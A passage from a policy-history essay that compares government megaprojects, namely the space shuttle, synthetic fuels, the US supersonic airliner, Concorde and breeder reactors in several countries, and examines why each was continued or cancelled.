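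Studies of individual votes in Congress give the theory some support. Pegram (1989), in *The Federal Photovoltaics Commercialization Program*, analysed votes on solar energy between 1975 and 1980. Ideology was the strongest influence, followed by how much a state or district stood to benefit from solar power. Federal solar spending and solar manufacturing in the state or district also had the expected effect, but a weaker one. Pegram reports that Cohen found an effect of local economic benefits on votes about synthetic fuels but none on votes about the breeder reactor. The breeder result is hard to interpret because Cohen measured local benefits by the presence of nuclear plants, which also attracted environmental opposition.

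Cohen and Noll tested their theory on the Clinch River breeder reactor and the space shuttle, and found that both appeared to fit. President Richard Nixon approved the shuttle in January 1972 as a reusable spacecraft that would make it much cheaper to reach orbit. NASA expected dozens of flights a year, starting in 1978. The shuttle first flew in April 1981 and never made more than nine flights in a year.

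In an interview published in 1991, Cohen said that the government had probably moved too fast on the shuttle, and that money for space science had paid for its overruns (Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). This fits the theory that politicians sacrifice research to build something visible. Cohen also said that small science projects rarely last long, so scientists and officials have a reason to make a project big enough to be hard to stop.

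The shuttle's purpose also changed. NASA had intended it to launch nearly all American satellites, including commercial ones. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, Ronald Reagan largely withdrew the fleet from commercial launches. NASA later used the shuttles mainly for research flights, repairs to the Hubble telescope and assembly of the space station. In 1993, the economist Weidenbaum, who opposed most technology subsidies, described the shuttle program in *A New Technology Policy for the United States?* as still trying to define its mission. He also cited GAO's finding that the development cost of a new shuttle booster motor had almost doubled, to $3.25 billion, while the need for it had declined. Congress cancelled the motor that year but kept the shuttle.

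Besides protecting jobs, the government kept the shuttle because it had come to depend on the programme. The Air Force had planned to launch its satellites on the shuttle and stop using most of its own rockets, so cancelling the shuttle would have left the military without enough launchers. When the programme ran short of money in 1979, President Jimmy Carter supported it partly because the government needed it to launch the satellites that would monitor Soviet compliance with arms treaties. After the Challenger accident, Congress paid for a replacement because the United States had no other way of sending astronauts into space. Officials who would never have approved the shuttle in 1972 could therefore have had good reasons to keep paying for it later, much like the ministry in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. The programme ended in 2011, more than seven years after President George W. Bush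 announced its retirement.

The US solar power programme lacked lasting political support. Federal spending on photovoltaics, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, rose from less than $1 million a year in 1972 and 1973 to $150 million in 1980, then fell to an average of less than $50 million a year under Reagan. Officials had spread the money among competing approaches and made later funding depend on progress. Pegram argues that this was a good way to develop the technology but a poor way to build political support, because no group of contractors depended heavily on the programme.

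The synthetic fuels programme is a harder case for the theory, because it did promise local jobs and Congress still ended it. In 1980, after two sharp rises in oil prices, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that would make oil and gas from coal, shale and similar materials, with a target equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. The corporation was to offer loan and price guarantees to private companies, which also had to risk their own money.

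The price American refiners paid for imported oil fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to about $27 in 1985. Exxon abandoned its Colony oil shale project in Colorado in May 1982, as the estimated cost rose. Congress withdrew most of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's remaining money in December 1985, and the corporation closed in April 1986. Weidenbaum puts the government's losses on synthetic fuels at $3 billion. He quotes Cohen and Noll, who wrote that the programme had "a quality of madness" and that the official studies had forecast losses of billions of dollars.

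This programme differed from the shuttle in several ways. Few plants had reached construction by 1985, so cancelling the programme threatened mostly jobs that did not yet exist, and Cohen and Noll would expect local interests to be weakest at that stage. Private companies had already withdrawn, as the model with several funders would suggest. The Reagan administration also disliked energy subsidies on principle. Perhaps most importantly, anyone could compare the cost of synthetic fuel with the price of oil, whereas the benefits of a crewed spacecraft have no market price.

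The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turns coal into gas, outlived the programme. It began production in 1984 with a federal loan guarantee, and its private owners defaulted on about $1.5 billion of debt in 1985. The Department of Energy took the plant over, kept it running and sold it in 1988. The construction money had already been spent, so the plant was worth operating as long as the gas sold for more than it cost to produce.

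## Why did the United States cancel its supersonic airliner while Britain and France finished Concorde?

Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner in November 1962, and President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a faster one in June 1963. Both programmes ran years late, and by the end of the decade officials in London and Washington were warning that the aircraft would lose money. Congress ended the American programme in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion and before Boeing had finished a prototype. Concorde cost about ten times its estimate and entered service in 1976, but only the British and French national airlines bought it.

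### The same fear on both sides of the Atlantic

Britain's programme began with the Supersonic Transport Aircraft Committee, which included the aircraft firms, the airlines and government researchers. In March 1959 it recommended an airliner that would cross the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound, and its chairman warned that Britain would never regain a competitive position if it did not start soon. The government first looked for an American partner, but American officials refused because they wanted an aircraft that flew at about three times the speed of sound. *The Road to Concorde* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) attributes the agreement with France to this refusal and to Britain's decision to apply to join the European Economic Community (EEC).

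Ministers knew that the commercial case was weak. In November 1962 R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, told the Cabinet that normal expectations of an economic return did not justify the project. The manufacturers wanted public money to cover Britain's whole share of development, and the state airline, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, would have preferred to wait and buy whichever supersonic aircraft turned out best. At a 1998 seminar of former officials and engineers, Sir Peter Baldwin, a Cabinet official in 1962, recalled Butler telling his colleagues that they would do it and would regret it. Baldwin said that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then told them he would not let President de Gaulle of France do it alone. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) contains the seminar transcript and many of the Cabinet papers.

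American officials reasoned in much the same way. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) took options on six Concordes in June 1963, and Kennedy announced the American programme the same month. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for his proposal, had found "no economic justification" for a supersonic transport, or SST. This account comes from *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s case history that openly sides with the project's critics but quotes extensively from official documents.

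Kennedy told Congress that the programme might be redirected or ended if engineers could not overcome technical problems, if the economics were poor, or if sonic booms disturbed the public too much. A sonic boom is the shock wave people hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound, and it follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route. The British and French governments set no such conditions and committed in a single stage to finishing the aircraft. In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee identified this as one of two main obstacles to controlling the cost.

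### Heavier, noisier and more expensive

An airliner that cruises at twice the speed of sound has very little weight to spare. Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds at take-off, and passengers and cargo made up only 6 per cent of that. Nick Gardner, who estimated its costs for the British government, used the wheels to show how added weight led to still more weight. When the aircraft grew heavier, it needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to carry the fuel, and even larger wheels. They redesigned Concorde at least twice, and each aircraft cost about four times as much to build as they had expected.

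Political decisions also raised the cost. The French wanted a medium-range aircraft and the British a transatlantic one, so work began on both before the governments dropped the medium-range version. Concorde's engine came from a British bomber, the TSR-2, and when Britain cancelled the bomber in 1965, the Concorde programme had to cover the whole cost of developing the engine.

| Date | Development cost, both countries | Expected sales |
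|---|---|---|
| 1959 | £75–95 million | 150–500 |
| 1962 | £150–170 million | Substantially fewer than 170 |
| 1966–67 | £500–600 million | 150 |
| Outcome | About £1,100 million | 9 ordered, 16 built |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so rising prices and the devaluation of the pound explain part of the increase. Including production, the public cost exceeded £1,700 million, of which Britain paid about £880 million.

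Some of the increase was predictable. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation, used the record of earlier aircraft to forecast Concorde's weight and schedule. His weight forecast was 5,000 pounds too low and his certification date was two years too early. His cost estimate was much closer than any other he knew of. His managing director told him to tear up the paper and took months to accept the analysis.

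Boeing had more serious difficulties. At the end of 1966 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the American programme, chose Boeing's "swing-wing" design, whose wings would extend for take-off and fold back for supersonic flight. After another year, Boeing admitted that the machinery for holding and moving the wings was too heavy. The FAA then accepted a much larger aircraft weighing 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target. Its expected sonic boom during acceleration was 3.5 pounds per square foot, compared with Kennedy's limit of 2. The FAA also chose the noisier of two competing engines.

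Airline interest was a poor guide to the fate of either aircraft. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* reports that airlines had taken 74 options on Concorde by 1967 and that Boeing collected 122 for its own airliner. The Concorde options only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called them "phoney orders". Pan Am gave up its options in January 1973 and other airlines soon followed, leaving only BOAC, with five aircraft on order, and Air France, with four.

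### How the American opponents won

In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. They averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, below Kennedy's limits. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had claimed compensation for broken glass and plaster. The FAA continued to base many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

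Organised opposition began in March 1967, when William Shurcliff, a physicist, and John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in his spare time. It grew to about 4,000 members, and its handbook, which Friends of the Earth helped turn into a paperback, sold more than 100,000 copies.

President Richard Nixon commissioned two reviews when he took office in 1969. Panels working for a committee of senior officials reported that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic boom intolerable, and doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. A group of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop paying for it. By then all three of Kennedy's reasons for reconsidering applied. In September Nixon continued the program anyway because he wanted the United States to keep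 its lead in air transport.

The administration kept the Garwin report secret until long after the debate ended. Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of the other committee's papers in 1969, but Congress still approved the money by a wide margin. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had opposed the aircraft in writing that March. A year later he defended it, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." Kennedy's conditions had little effect because the officials who had to apply them worked for the programme's sponsor.

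Congress changed its mind in 1970, when the SST became a national issue in an election year. Garwin testified that the aircraft would be as loud at the airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, the president's chief environmental adviser, warned that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. Fifteen prominent economists, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project.

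The administration also appealed to local interests by having the Department of Transportation send every member of Congress a map of the subcontracts their state could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, then drew a map for the opponents showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received in contracts. The main supporters in the Senate, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, represented Boeing's home state of Washington and held powerful committee posts. One of Magnuson's aides later said that trading votes and pressuring colleagues had failed because the whole country was watching. That account fits the argument in *The Technology Pork Barrel* that local benefits sway fewer votes on very large projects.

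| Date | Chamber | For funding | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 12 May 1971 | House | 201 | 195 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

Although the Senate voted against funding the SST in December 1970, negotiators from the two chambers kept the money in their joint bill. The Senate blocked that bill on 29 December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). A compromise then funded the SST until the end of March and provided for a separate vote on its future. In that vote the House rejected the programme, by 218 to 204 in a preliminary count and 215 to 204 when members' names were recorded, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later the Senate refused to restore the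 money. HistoryLink puts the resulting layoffs at 7,500.

In May 1971 the House reversed itself again and voted to continue the programme. Nixon welcomed the vote in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* and repeated that production would not begin until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. A week later the Senate removed the $85.3 million involved. In July the House agreed by 307 to 99 to the Senate's terms for winding the programme up, according to Voteview's congressional voting record, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 144*. A shift of three votes would have changed the House's decision in May, but by then the Senate majority against the project was large.

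### A treaty without a way out

The Anglo-French treaty of 29 November 1962 had seven short articles. It committed the two countries to sharing the work, spending and sales proceeds equally. It set no limit on the cost and, unlike the later ITER agreement, had no provision for withdrawal.

Those involved gave different reasons for the omission. Colleagues told Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, that it was deliberate because the British expected the French to back out. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had conducted most of the negotiations, told Christopher Benjamin, who worked for two of the ministers responsible, that nobody could begin something so large with the French by assuming that they would stop. Aubrey Jones, who had first suggested working with France in 1959, wanted a joint project partly because the British Treasury would find it harder to cancel. At least some of the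 founders therefore meant the treaty to make it harder for later governments to withdraw.

In October 1964, less than two years after Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty, a new Labour government under Harold Wilson inherited a balance-of-payments crisis and announced that it wanted to re-examine the project. The government's lawyers advised that France would win a case at the International Court of Justice, and that the damages might reach £200 million. Johnman and Lynch (2002) explain in *A treaty too far?* that ministers found they were dealing with a treaty instead of a commercial contract, and concluded that leaving might cost more than staying. In January 1965 they announced that Britain would stand by the treaty.

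It is unclear whether France would have sued. Jenkins later heard, from senior sources he could not verify, that the French had been about to give way. He thought a private approach would have led to a quiet, agreed ending, and that the public announcement had saved Concorde. Handel Davies, who was in close contact with French officials at the time, had no doubt that they would have gone to court. M. J. Michell, who joined the British Concorde team in 1969, gathered many years later that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose.

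The precedents Denza had researched suggested that Britain would have to pay damages for the losses its withdrawal caused. If France finished Concorde alone, Britain could end up paying half the bill while France took all the credit. Cost overruns therefore made it more expensive for Britain to withdraw, even as they made Concorde a worse investment.

By June 1966 Britain had spent about £40 million of an expected £250 million on Concorde. Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet secretary, told Wilson that the economic case for withdrawing was stronger than ever, but that leaving might cost nearly as much as staying. In January 1968 ministers had estimates that cancelling would save about £200 million, but would cost £50 million in payments to British firms and perhaps another £200 million in damages. On these figures, leaving was cheaper if the chance of paying the full damages was below 75 per cent.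 The attorney general thought an award was likely. Some ministers still wanted to leave because they believed the estimates of future spending were too low.

The Cabinet decided to stay in the project while looking for a lawful way out. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, reached an understanding with his French counterpart that year to judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. Within about a year the two governments disagreed about what this meant, as Britain thought it allowed cancellation if the aircraft could not cover its costs, while France wanted to continue whatever the forecasts showed.

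In July 1970 ministers in Edward Heath's Conservative government heard that withdrawing from Concorde might lead to damages of between £40 million and £230 million. In September the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, advised them that all further spending would be a loss, even on the most favourable assumptions and with past spending written off. Heath continued with the project because Britain was negotiating to join the EEC and he did not want to appear before the International Court.

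By the time Wilson returned to office in March 1974, a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that Concorde's market had virtually disappeared, which strengthened Britain's legal case for leaving. The Cabinet preferred to cancel with French consent, but in June the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, refused. In July Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish the 16 aircraft already under way, rather than the 19 France had wanted. Only 11 of the 16 had a customer or were needed for testing.

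### Was it the "Concorde fallacy"?

The phrase "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. In 1976 Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle criticised the theory that animals are less likely to desert their young the more they have already invested in them. Dawkins compared this reasoning to refusing to scrap Concorde because of the money already spent. In 1980 he and Jane Brockmann published "Do digger wasps commit the Concorde fallacy?" The relevant Cabinet papers were still secret, and Dawkins was making a point about evolution, not British policy.

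The papers give little support to the idea that Britain continued because of what it had already spent. Sir Philip Jones, who ran the British side of the programme in the early 1970s, recalled that ministers considered cancellation every three to six months. Trend's advice in 1966 and 1970 compared future costs with future benefits and did not treat past spending as a reason to continue. Britain had also spent less than the United States. It had spent no more than £40 million (about $110 million at the time) when Wilson's government gave up its first attempt to leave, while the United States had spent about eight times as much when Congress abandoned its own programme.

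Another kind of bias may have played a part. Jenkins feared that whenever the government refused money for something else, its opponents would bring up the £200 million it had wasted on damages. He expected the damages to seem much more real to the public than the savings. Michell similarly described the yearly payments as large but bearable, and remembered a constant feeling that all would be well after the next hurdle. Officials who felt this way were underestimating the cost to complete, which is a different mistake from treating the money already spent as a reason to continue.

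Jobs seem to have mattered less in Britain than in France. Butler's committee concluded in 1962 that the British aircraft industry did not need the airliner in the short term, and officials found in April 1974 that cancellation would have little effect on the industry. Benn, who was responsible for Concorde in both 1968 and 1974, did face pressure over jobs, though, because he represented Bristol, where much of the British work took place. Workers at a mass meeting there passed him a note reminding him that his job depended on them. Michell remembered employment as a real concern, but seldom as important as European policy and technological leadership. The French government worried about jobs in Toulouse, and President Georges Pompidou thought cancellation would damage France's prestige and his own. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, estimated that more than 90 per cent of the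 French public opposed cancelling Concorde.

European diplomacy explains Heath's decisions better than Wilson's. In 1967 Trend pointed out that continuing with Concorde had not made France any less hostile to British membership of the EEC. Britain joined the EEC in January 1973 but still did not withdraw unilaterally from Concorde in 1974, when the Lord Chancellor warned that breaking a treaty would cause severe political damage.

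Sakade concludes that staying cost Britain more than the penalty for leaving would have. That is plausible for 1970, because a court would probably have set the damages using estimates that later proved far too low. But the damages would have depended on whether France finished the aircraft alone, and most evidence of French intentions comes from British officials and from memories recorded decades later. Even if Sakade is right, Britain's mistake was overestimating the cost of leaving, so "Concorde fallacy" is a misleading name for it.

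### Separating the treaty from everything else

The American and European programmes differed in too many ways for the treaty to explain the whole contrast. Concorde flew in 1969, while Boeing still had no aircraft to show Congress in 1971. Boeing also had a successful subsonic business to fall back on, and Nixon could not warn Congress that cancelling would mean paying damages. British governments usually control the House of Commons, so Parliament's critical reports on Concorde had little effect.

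Airbus is a closer comparison because it involved the same British government and also made partners of Britain and France. The two countries and West Germany agreed to develop this subsonic airliner in September 1967 under a memorandum of understanding, which was much weaker than a treaty. Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* describes how British ministers doubted that Airbus would sell and withdrew in the spring of 1969. They also left because the partners had redesigned the aircraft and would not promise to use Rolls-Royce engines, and because a British firm was proposing a rival. Airbus was still on paper, so leaving cost little. Even so, a government that felt unable to leave Concorde left Airbus within two years of signing. France had also pulled out of a joint military aircraft project with Britain, and Michell noted that it had done so without penalty. Airbus went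 on to challenge Boeing around the world, so Britain should probably have stayed in the agreement that was easier to leave.

The Soviet Union had no foreign partner to compensate and no legislature that could refuse the money. Its Tupolev Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and regular passenger flights did not begin until November 1977. Aeroflot, the state airline, stopped them after seven months and 55 flights, shortly after another Tu-144 crashed during testing. The government formally ended the programme in 1983. The Tu-144 is weak evidence about legislatures, because the Soviet state published little about its reasons, but it shows that a government can abandon a prestigious aircraft without a public vote. British Airways and Air France kept flying Concorde until 2003, after their governments had written off the cost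 of buying the aircraft.

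## Why did breeder reactor programmes end at such different stages?

Almost a dozen countries had major programmes to commercialise breeder reactors in the mid-1980s, according to *World status of fast reactor development* by Efimenko, O'Hara and Laue. The United States cancelled its demonstration reactor during site preparation. West Germany finished one but never started it up. France closed one after 11 years, and Japan kept one for 22 years although it hardly ever ran. Russia, India and China have continued their programmes.

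| Reactor | Early estimate | Later cost | Stage at the end | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, US | $400 million | Over $4 billion to finish, about $1.7 billion spent | Site preparation, most parts ordered | Senate, October 1983 |
| Kalkar (SNR-300), West Germany | About DM 1.5 billion | About DM 7 billion | Complete, never fuelled | Federal government and companies, March 1991 |
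| Superphénix, France | About FRF 14 billion | FRF 26 billion to build, about FRF 65 billion in all | 11 years after start-up | New government, 1997–98 |
| Monju, Japan | ¥400 billion | ¥590 billion to build, about ¥1 trillion in all | 22 years after start-up | Cabinet ministers, December 2016 |

Ordinary reactors run on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction but turns into plutonium, a usable fuel, when it absorbs neutrons. A breeder reactor surrounds its core with a blanket of uranium-238 and makes more plutonium than it consumes. It does this best with fast neutrons, which water would slow down, so nearly all breeders have used liquid sodium as a coolant. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, which makes leaks dangerous and repairs slow.

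In the 1960s planners expected the world's nuclear capacity to double every decade and uranium to run short. A breeder could get about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as a conventional reactor. It could also make more fuel than it used, which the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) advertised with the example of a boy who used three truckloads of plutonium to power New York for a year and had four left.

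### When the case for breeders failed

The first assumption to fail was about electricity demand, which grew much more slowly after the oil shock of 1973–74 than utilities had planned for. In 1974 the AEC still projected that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008, enough to generate about four times the electricity the country used in 2008. Actual capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts. These figures come from *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), a history by arms-control experts who are mostly sceptical of breeders, though Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote its chapter on Russia, did not share the pessimism of its overview.

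The uranium forecast took longer to prove wrong because the price rose at first, from $6 a pound in 1973 to $40 in 1976. This looked like the shortage breeder advocates had predicted. High prices led prospectors to search for more uranium, and they found large, rich deposits in Canada and Australia just as utilities were cancelling reactors. By 1985 the price had fallen to $15.

Uranium would have had to become very expensive to justify breeders, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. At $130 a kilogram, more than twice its usual price between the peaks of the late 1970s and the late 2000s, uranium accounts for about 5 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new ordinary reactor. A breeder needs far less uranium but costs more to build. Until late 1975 American officials assumed that this extra building cost would disappear within 15 years, but in 1977 they estimated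 that it would always be 25 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, breeders would be worth building only if uranium reached $450 to $1,350 a kilogram.

Linda Cohen told Michaud that by 1975 none of the original assumptions still held. That date is a little early for uranium, because its price was still rising, but US government figures from 1977 onward supported her conclusion.

### Clinch River

Richard Nixon asked Congress for a demonstration breeder on 4 June 1971, two weeks after the Senate finally rejected the supersonic airliner. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) argues that Nixon saw the reactor as a chance to recover lost political ground. Sokolski campaigned against the reactor in the early 1980s, and his source here is David Freeman, a Nixon adviser. By Freeman's account, the president asked the chairman of the AEC whether this was another supersonic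 transport. The chairman said it certainly was not, and Nixon replied that they would go ahead anyway.

The project, on the Clinch River in Tennessee, soon reached a stalemate. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium it had separated for its own breeder programme. Jimmy Carter, who feared that other countries would do the same, suspended the reactor's licensing in 1977 and asked Congress to end the project. Congress kept funding it. Carter complained in his "Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement" that the law compelled him to spend $15 million a month on it. Because the builders could not start construction, they ordered components and stored them in warehouses. Ronald Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981, and by the end of 1982 the project had most of its parts on hand or on order.

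Cohen told Michaud that the project had subcontractors all over the country, and that the government cut breeder research to pay for it. Sokolski says that a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in return for their votes. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, represented Tennessee. Cohen found that local benefits did not sway votes on the breeder, but her measure left out subcontracts, so her finding does not contradict these accounts.

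Supporters of the Clinch River reactor often argued that cancelling it would cost as much as finishing it. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982), a paper from a conservative think tank, disputed this, citing a House Science and Technology Committee estimate that stopping would cost less than $50 million. This was probably too low. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) gave the Department of Energy's range of $248 million to $422 million, and warned that utilities and contractors might also sue. But the department needed another $2.2 billion to finish the reactor, more than five times the highest of these estimates. GAO's range in 1979 had been $152 million to $350 million, so delay had also made stopping more expensive.

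The electricity companies had promised $257 million when officials expected the Clinch River reactor to cost $400 million, and they never raised their offer. In 1983 their representatives proposed that private investors put in $825 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) calculated that this would cost the government $248 million more than paying for everything itself, because the plan guaranteed the investors a return and left taxpayers to cover every overrun.

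The same analysis has enough figures to apply the decision rule for late projects. If the plant ran at 65 per cent of capacity, it would earn about $110 million a year after operating costs, for 30 years from 1991. At the office's interest rate of 6.75 per cent, that income was worth about $0.9 billion in 1984, while the government's remaining construction payments were worth about $1.8 billion. Finishing would therefore have lost about $0.9 billion and stopping would have cost perhaps $0.4 billion, so finishing was justified only if the knowledge gained was worth at least $0.5 billion. England (1982), in *The Clinch River Folly*, argued that the United States could learn more, for much less, by buying French patents and keeping a few observers at the French reactor.

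The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reported that a House committee voted against the Clinch River reactor in 1981. But the Senate saved the project three times by one or two votes, according to England and to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, a scorecard by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

| Date | Body | Vote | Effect |
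|---|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | House Science and Technology Committee | 22–18 | Against funding |
| 1981 | Senate | 48–46 | Rejected halving the money |
| September 1982 | Senate | Margin of one | Kept the funding |
| 16 December 1982 | Senate | 49–48 | Kept the funding |
| 26 October 1983 | Senate | 56–40 | Refused the funding |

The main change was that conservatives joined environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons, who had different reasons for wanting to end the Clinch River project. Heritage had supported the reactor until Sokolski, then working there, pointed out to its research director that the money was going to the home state of Howard Baker, whom the organisation detested. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) also reported a story that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for a tax increase.

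Two events in 1983 may have moved the last few senators. The Department of Energy had filmed tests in which concrete exploded on contact with molten sodium. It showed the film privately to supportive members' staff because the reactor would now need a steel lining costing hundreds of millions of dollars. One aide told Sokolski that several members changed their votes. The Congressional Budget Office published its analysis a month before the vote. Sokolski may overstate the influence of events he took part in, but the project had previously survived by one vote, so a small loss of support could end it.

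### Kalkar

West Germany began building its SNR-300 reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, in 1973, with Belgium and the Netherlands as minor partners. By late 1982 the group of companies paying for it had broken up, and parliament had to increase the subsidy or cancel the project. It chose to continue. In April 1983 the utilities and manufacturers raised their share to DM 1.42 billion, or 22 per cent of the cost (Kitschelt, 1986, *Four theories of public policy making and fast breeder reactor development*). That implies a total of about DM 6.5 billion, more than four times the original estimate.

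Builders finished West Germany's SNR-300 breeder reactor at Kalkar in 1985. German states license nuclear plants in stages on behalf of the federal government, and North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the permit to load the fuel. Its Social Democratic government had turned against the breeder, and the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 hardened its position. The federal government ordered the state to stop commissioning new safety reviews. The state sued, and in May 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the federal government.

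Ten months later the federal research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, and the companies gave up on the plant anyway. Keeping it ready, with its sodium liquid and staff on site, cost roughly DM 100 million a year. The state government could still find reasons to delay, at very little expense to itself, so it could outlast the owners even if it lost the legal argument. A Dutch businessman later turned the site into an amusement park.

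### Superphénix

French officials faced fewer obstacles at the start. A small council under President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing decided in April 1976 to build Superphénix, and work at the site began immediately, a year before the government issued the decree authorising the plant. In July 1977 about 50,000 people demonstrated nearby, and a police grenade killed a local teacher, but construction continued. André Giraud, head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that 540 commercial breeders would be running worldwide by 2000.

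Superphénix started in September 1985. In 1987 its operators found a sodium leak in a tank used for moving fuel. The main contractor had laid off more than half its engineers, and the specialist who managed the tank's database had left, so nobody could open the database for some time. The reactor restarted in April 1989. Air leaked into the sodium the next year, and then heavy snow brought down the roof of the turbine hall.

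In May 1991 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the restart licence after French and Swiss opponents challenged it. Hearings and inquiries delayed a new licence for another three years. In 1996 the reactor produced almost half of its lifetime output. In February 1997 the court annulled the new licence too.

Lionel Jospin, a Socialist, became prime minister in June 1997 in coalition with the Greens, whose election platform began with closing the Superphénix breeder reactor. Within weeks he told parliament that France would abandon it. Some top managers at Electricité de France, the state utility that paid more than half of the cost, had long considered the reactor an expensive mistake, so the Greens faced weak resistance.

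Closing the reactor was probably right, even though the construction money had already been spent. National auditors put its running costs at FRF 1.7 billion a year. Cochran and colleagues credit it with earning about FRF 1 billion from some 3.65 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. At that price, it had to run at nearly 60 per cent of capacity to cover its running costs, but its lifetime average was less than 7 per cent.

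### Monju

Japan's Monju reactor had supplied power for less than four months when sodium leaked past a broken temperature sensor and caught fire on 8 December 1995. The fire injured nobody and released no radioactivity, but the operator tried to cover up the accident. Public anger and lawsuits helped keep the reactor shut for more than 14 years. It restarted in May 2010 and stopped again about three months later, after a refuelling machine fell into the reactor vessel.

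Tatsujiro Suzuki's chapter on Japan in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* explains why the government persisted. The operator had a legal duty to develop breeders, and the surrounding communities received annual payments for hosting nuclear plants. Utilities were running out of room for spent fuel and wanted to send it to a reprocessing plant, which separates out the plutonium. Breeders were the long-term justification for that plant. In 1956, when officials first planned breeders, they expected commercial ones in the 1970s. By 2006 they expected them in about 2050.

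After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan created a more independent nuclear regulator. In November 2015 the regulator found that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency was not competent to run the Monju reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese government says Monju will be scrapped*. The government could not find another operator. In December 2016 ministers decided to decommission Monju, which had run for only 250 days, according to the Millennium Post's *Japan cancels failed $9bn Monju nuclear reactor* (2016).

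According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan decides to decommission the Monju reactor* (2016), a restart would have taken about eight years and ¥540 billion, while dismantling would cost about ¥375 billion. The difference understates the savings from closure, because Japan would eventually have had to dismantle a restarted reactor too. Closure avoided most of the ¥540 billion and only brought forward the cost of dismantling.

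The governor of Fukui, the prefecture that hosts Monju, said of the closure, "We will never accept this" (World Nuclear News' *Local opposition to dismantling of Japanese fast reactor*). He could not prevent it, unlike the regional government at Kalkar, which could block that reactor's start because it issued the permits. Japanese ministers softened the decision by keeping the goal of developing fast reactors, partly through ASTRID, a planned French demonstration reactor that France shelved in 2019.

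### Russia, India and China

Russia has scaled back and delayed its breeder programme but has not ended it. The BN-600 reactor has run since 1980 and the larger BN-800 since 2015, and both were still operating in 2026. The BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires, but its steam generators were in separate compartments, so crews could repair one while the reactor kept running. It has been fuelled mainly with enriched uranium, so in practice it has not bred its own fuel. In the early 1980s Soviet planners wanted five BN-800s. Russia has built one, which cost about 40 per cent more per kilowatt than a standard Russian reactor, and has repeatedly postponed the BN-800's successor.

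India began building a 500-megawatt breeder in 2004 and expected to finish in 2010. Engineers started loading the core in March 2024, and at the end of 2025 the reactor was still not supplying power. Its cost had more than doubled. India had more reason than most countries to worry about its uranium supply, because most suppliers refused to sell to it between its 1974 nuclear test and 2008. The reactor also has military value, because it could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year and India has kept it outside international inspection.

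China was considering two Russian breeders in 2010 but chose its own design. It started building a 600-megawatt reactor in Fujian province in 2017 and a second in 2020. Officials have published little about either, but outside analysts believe the first began running at low power in 2023. The 1960s forecast of rapidly growing nuclear capacity also came closest to being right in China.

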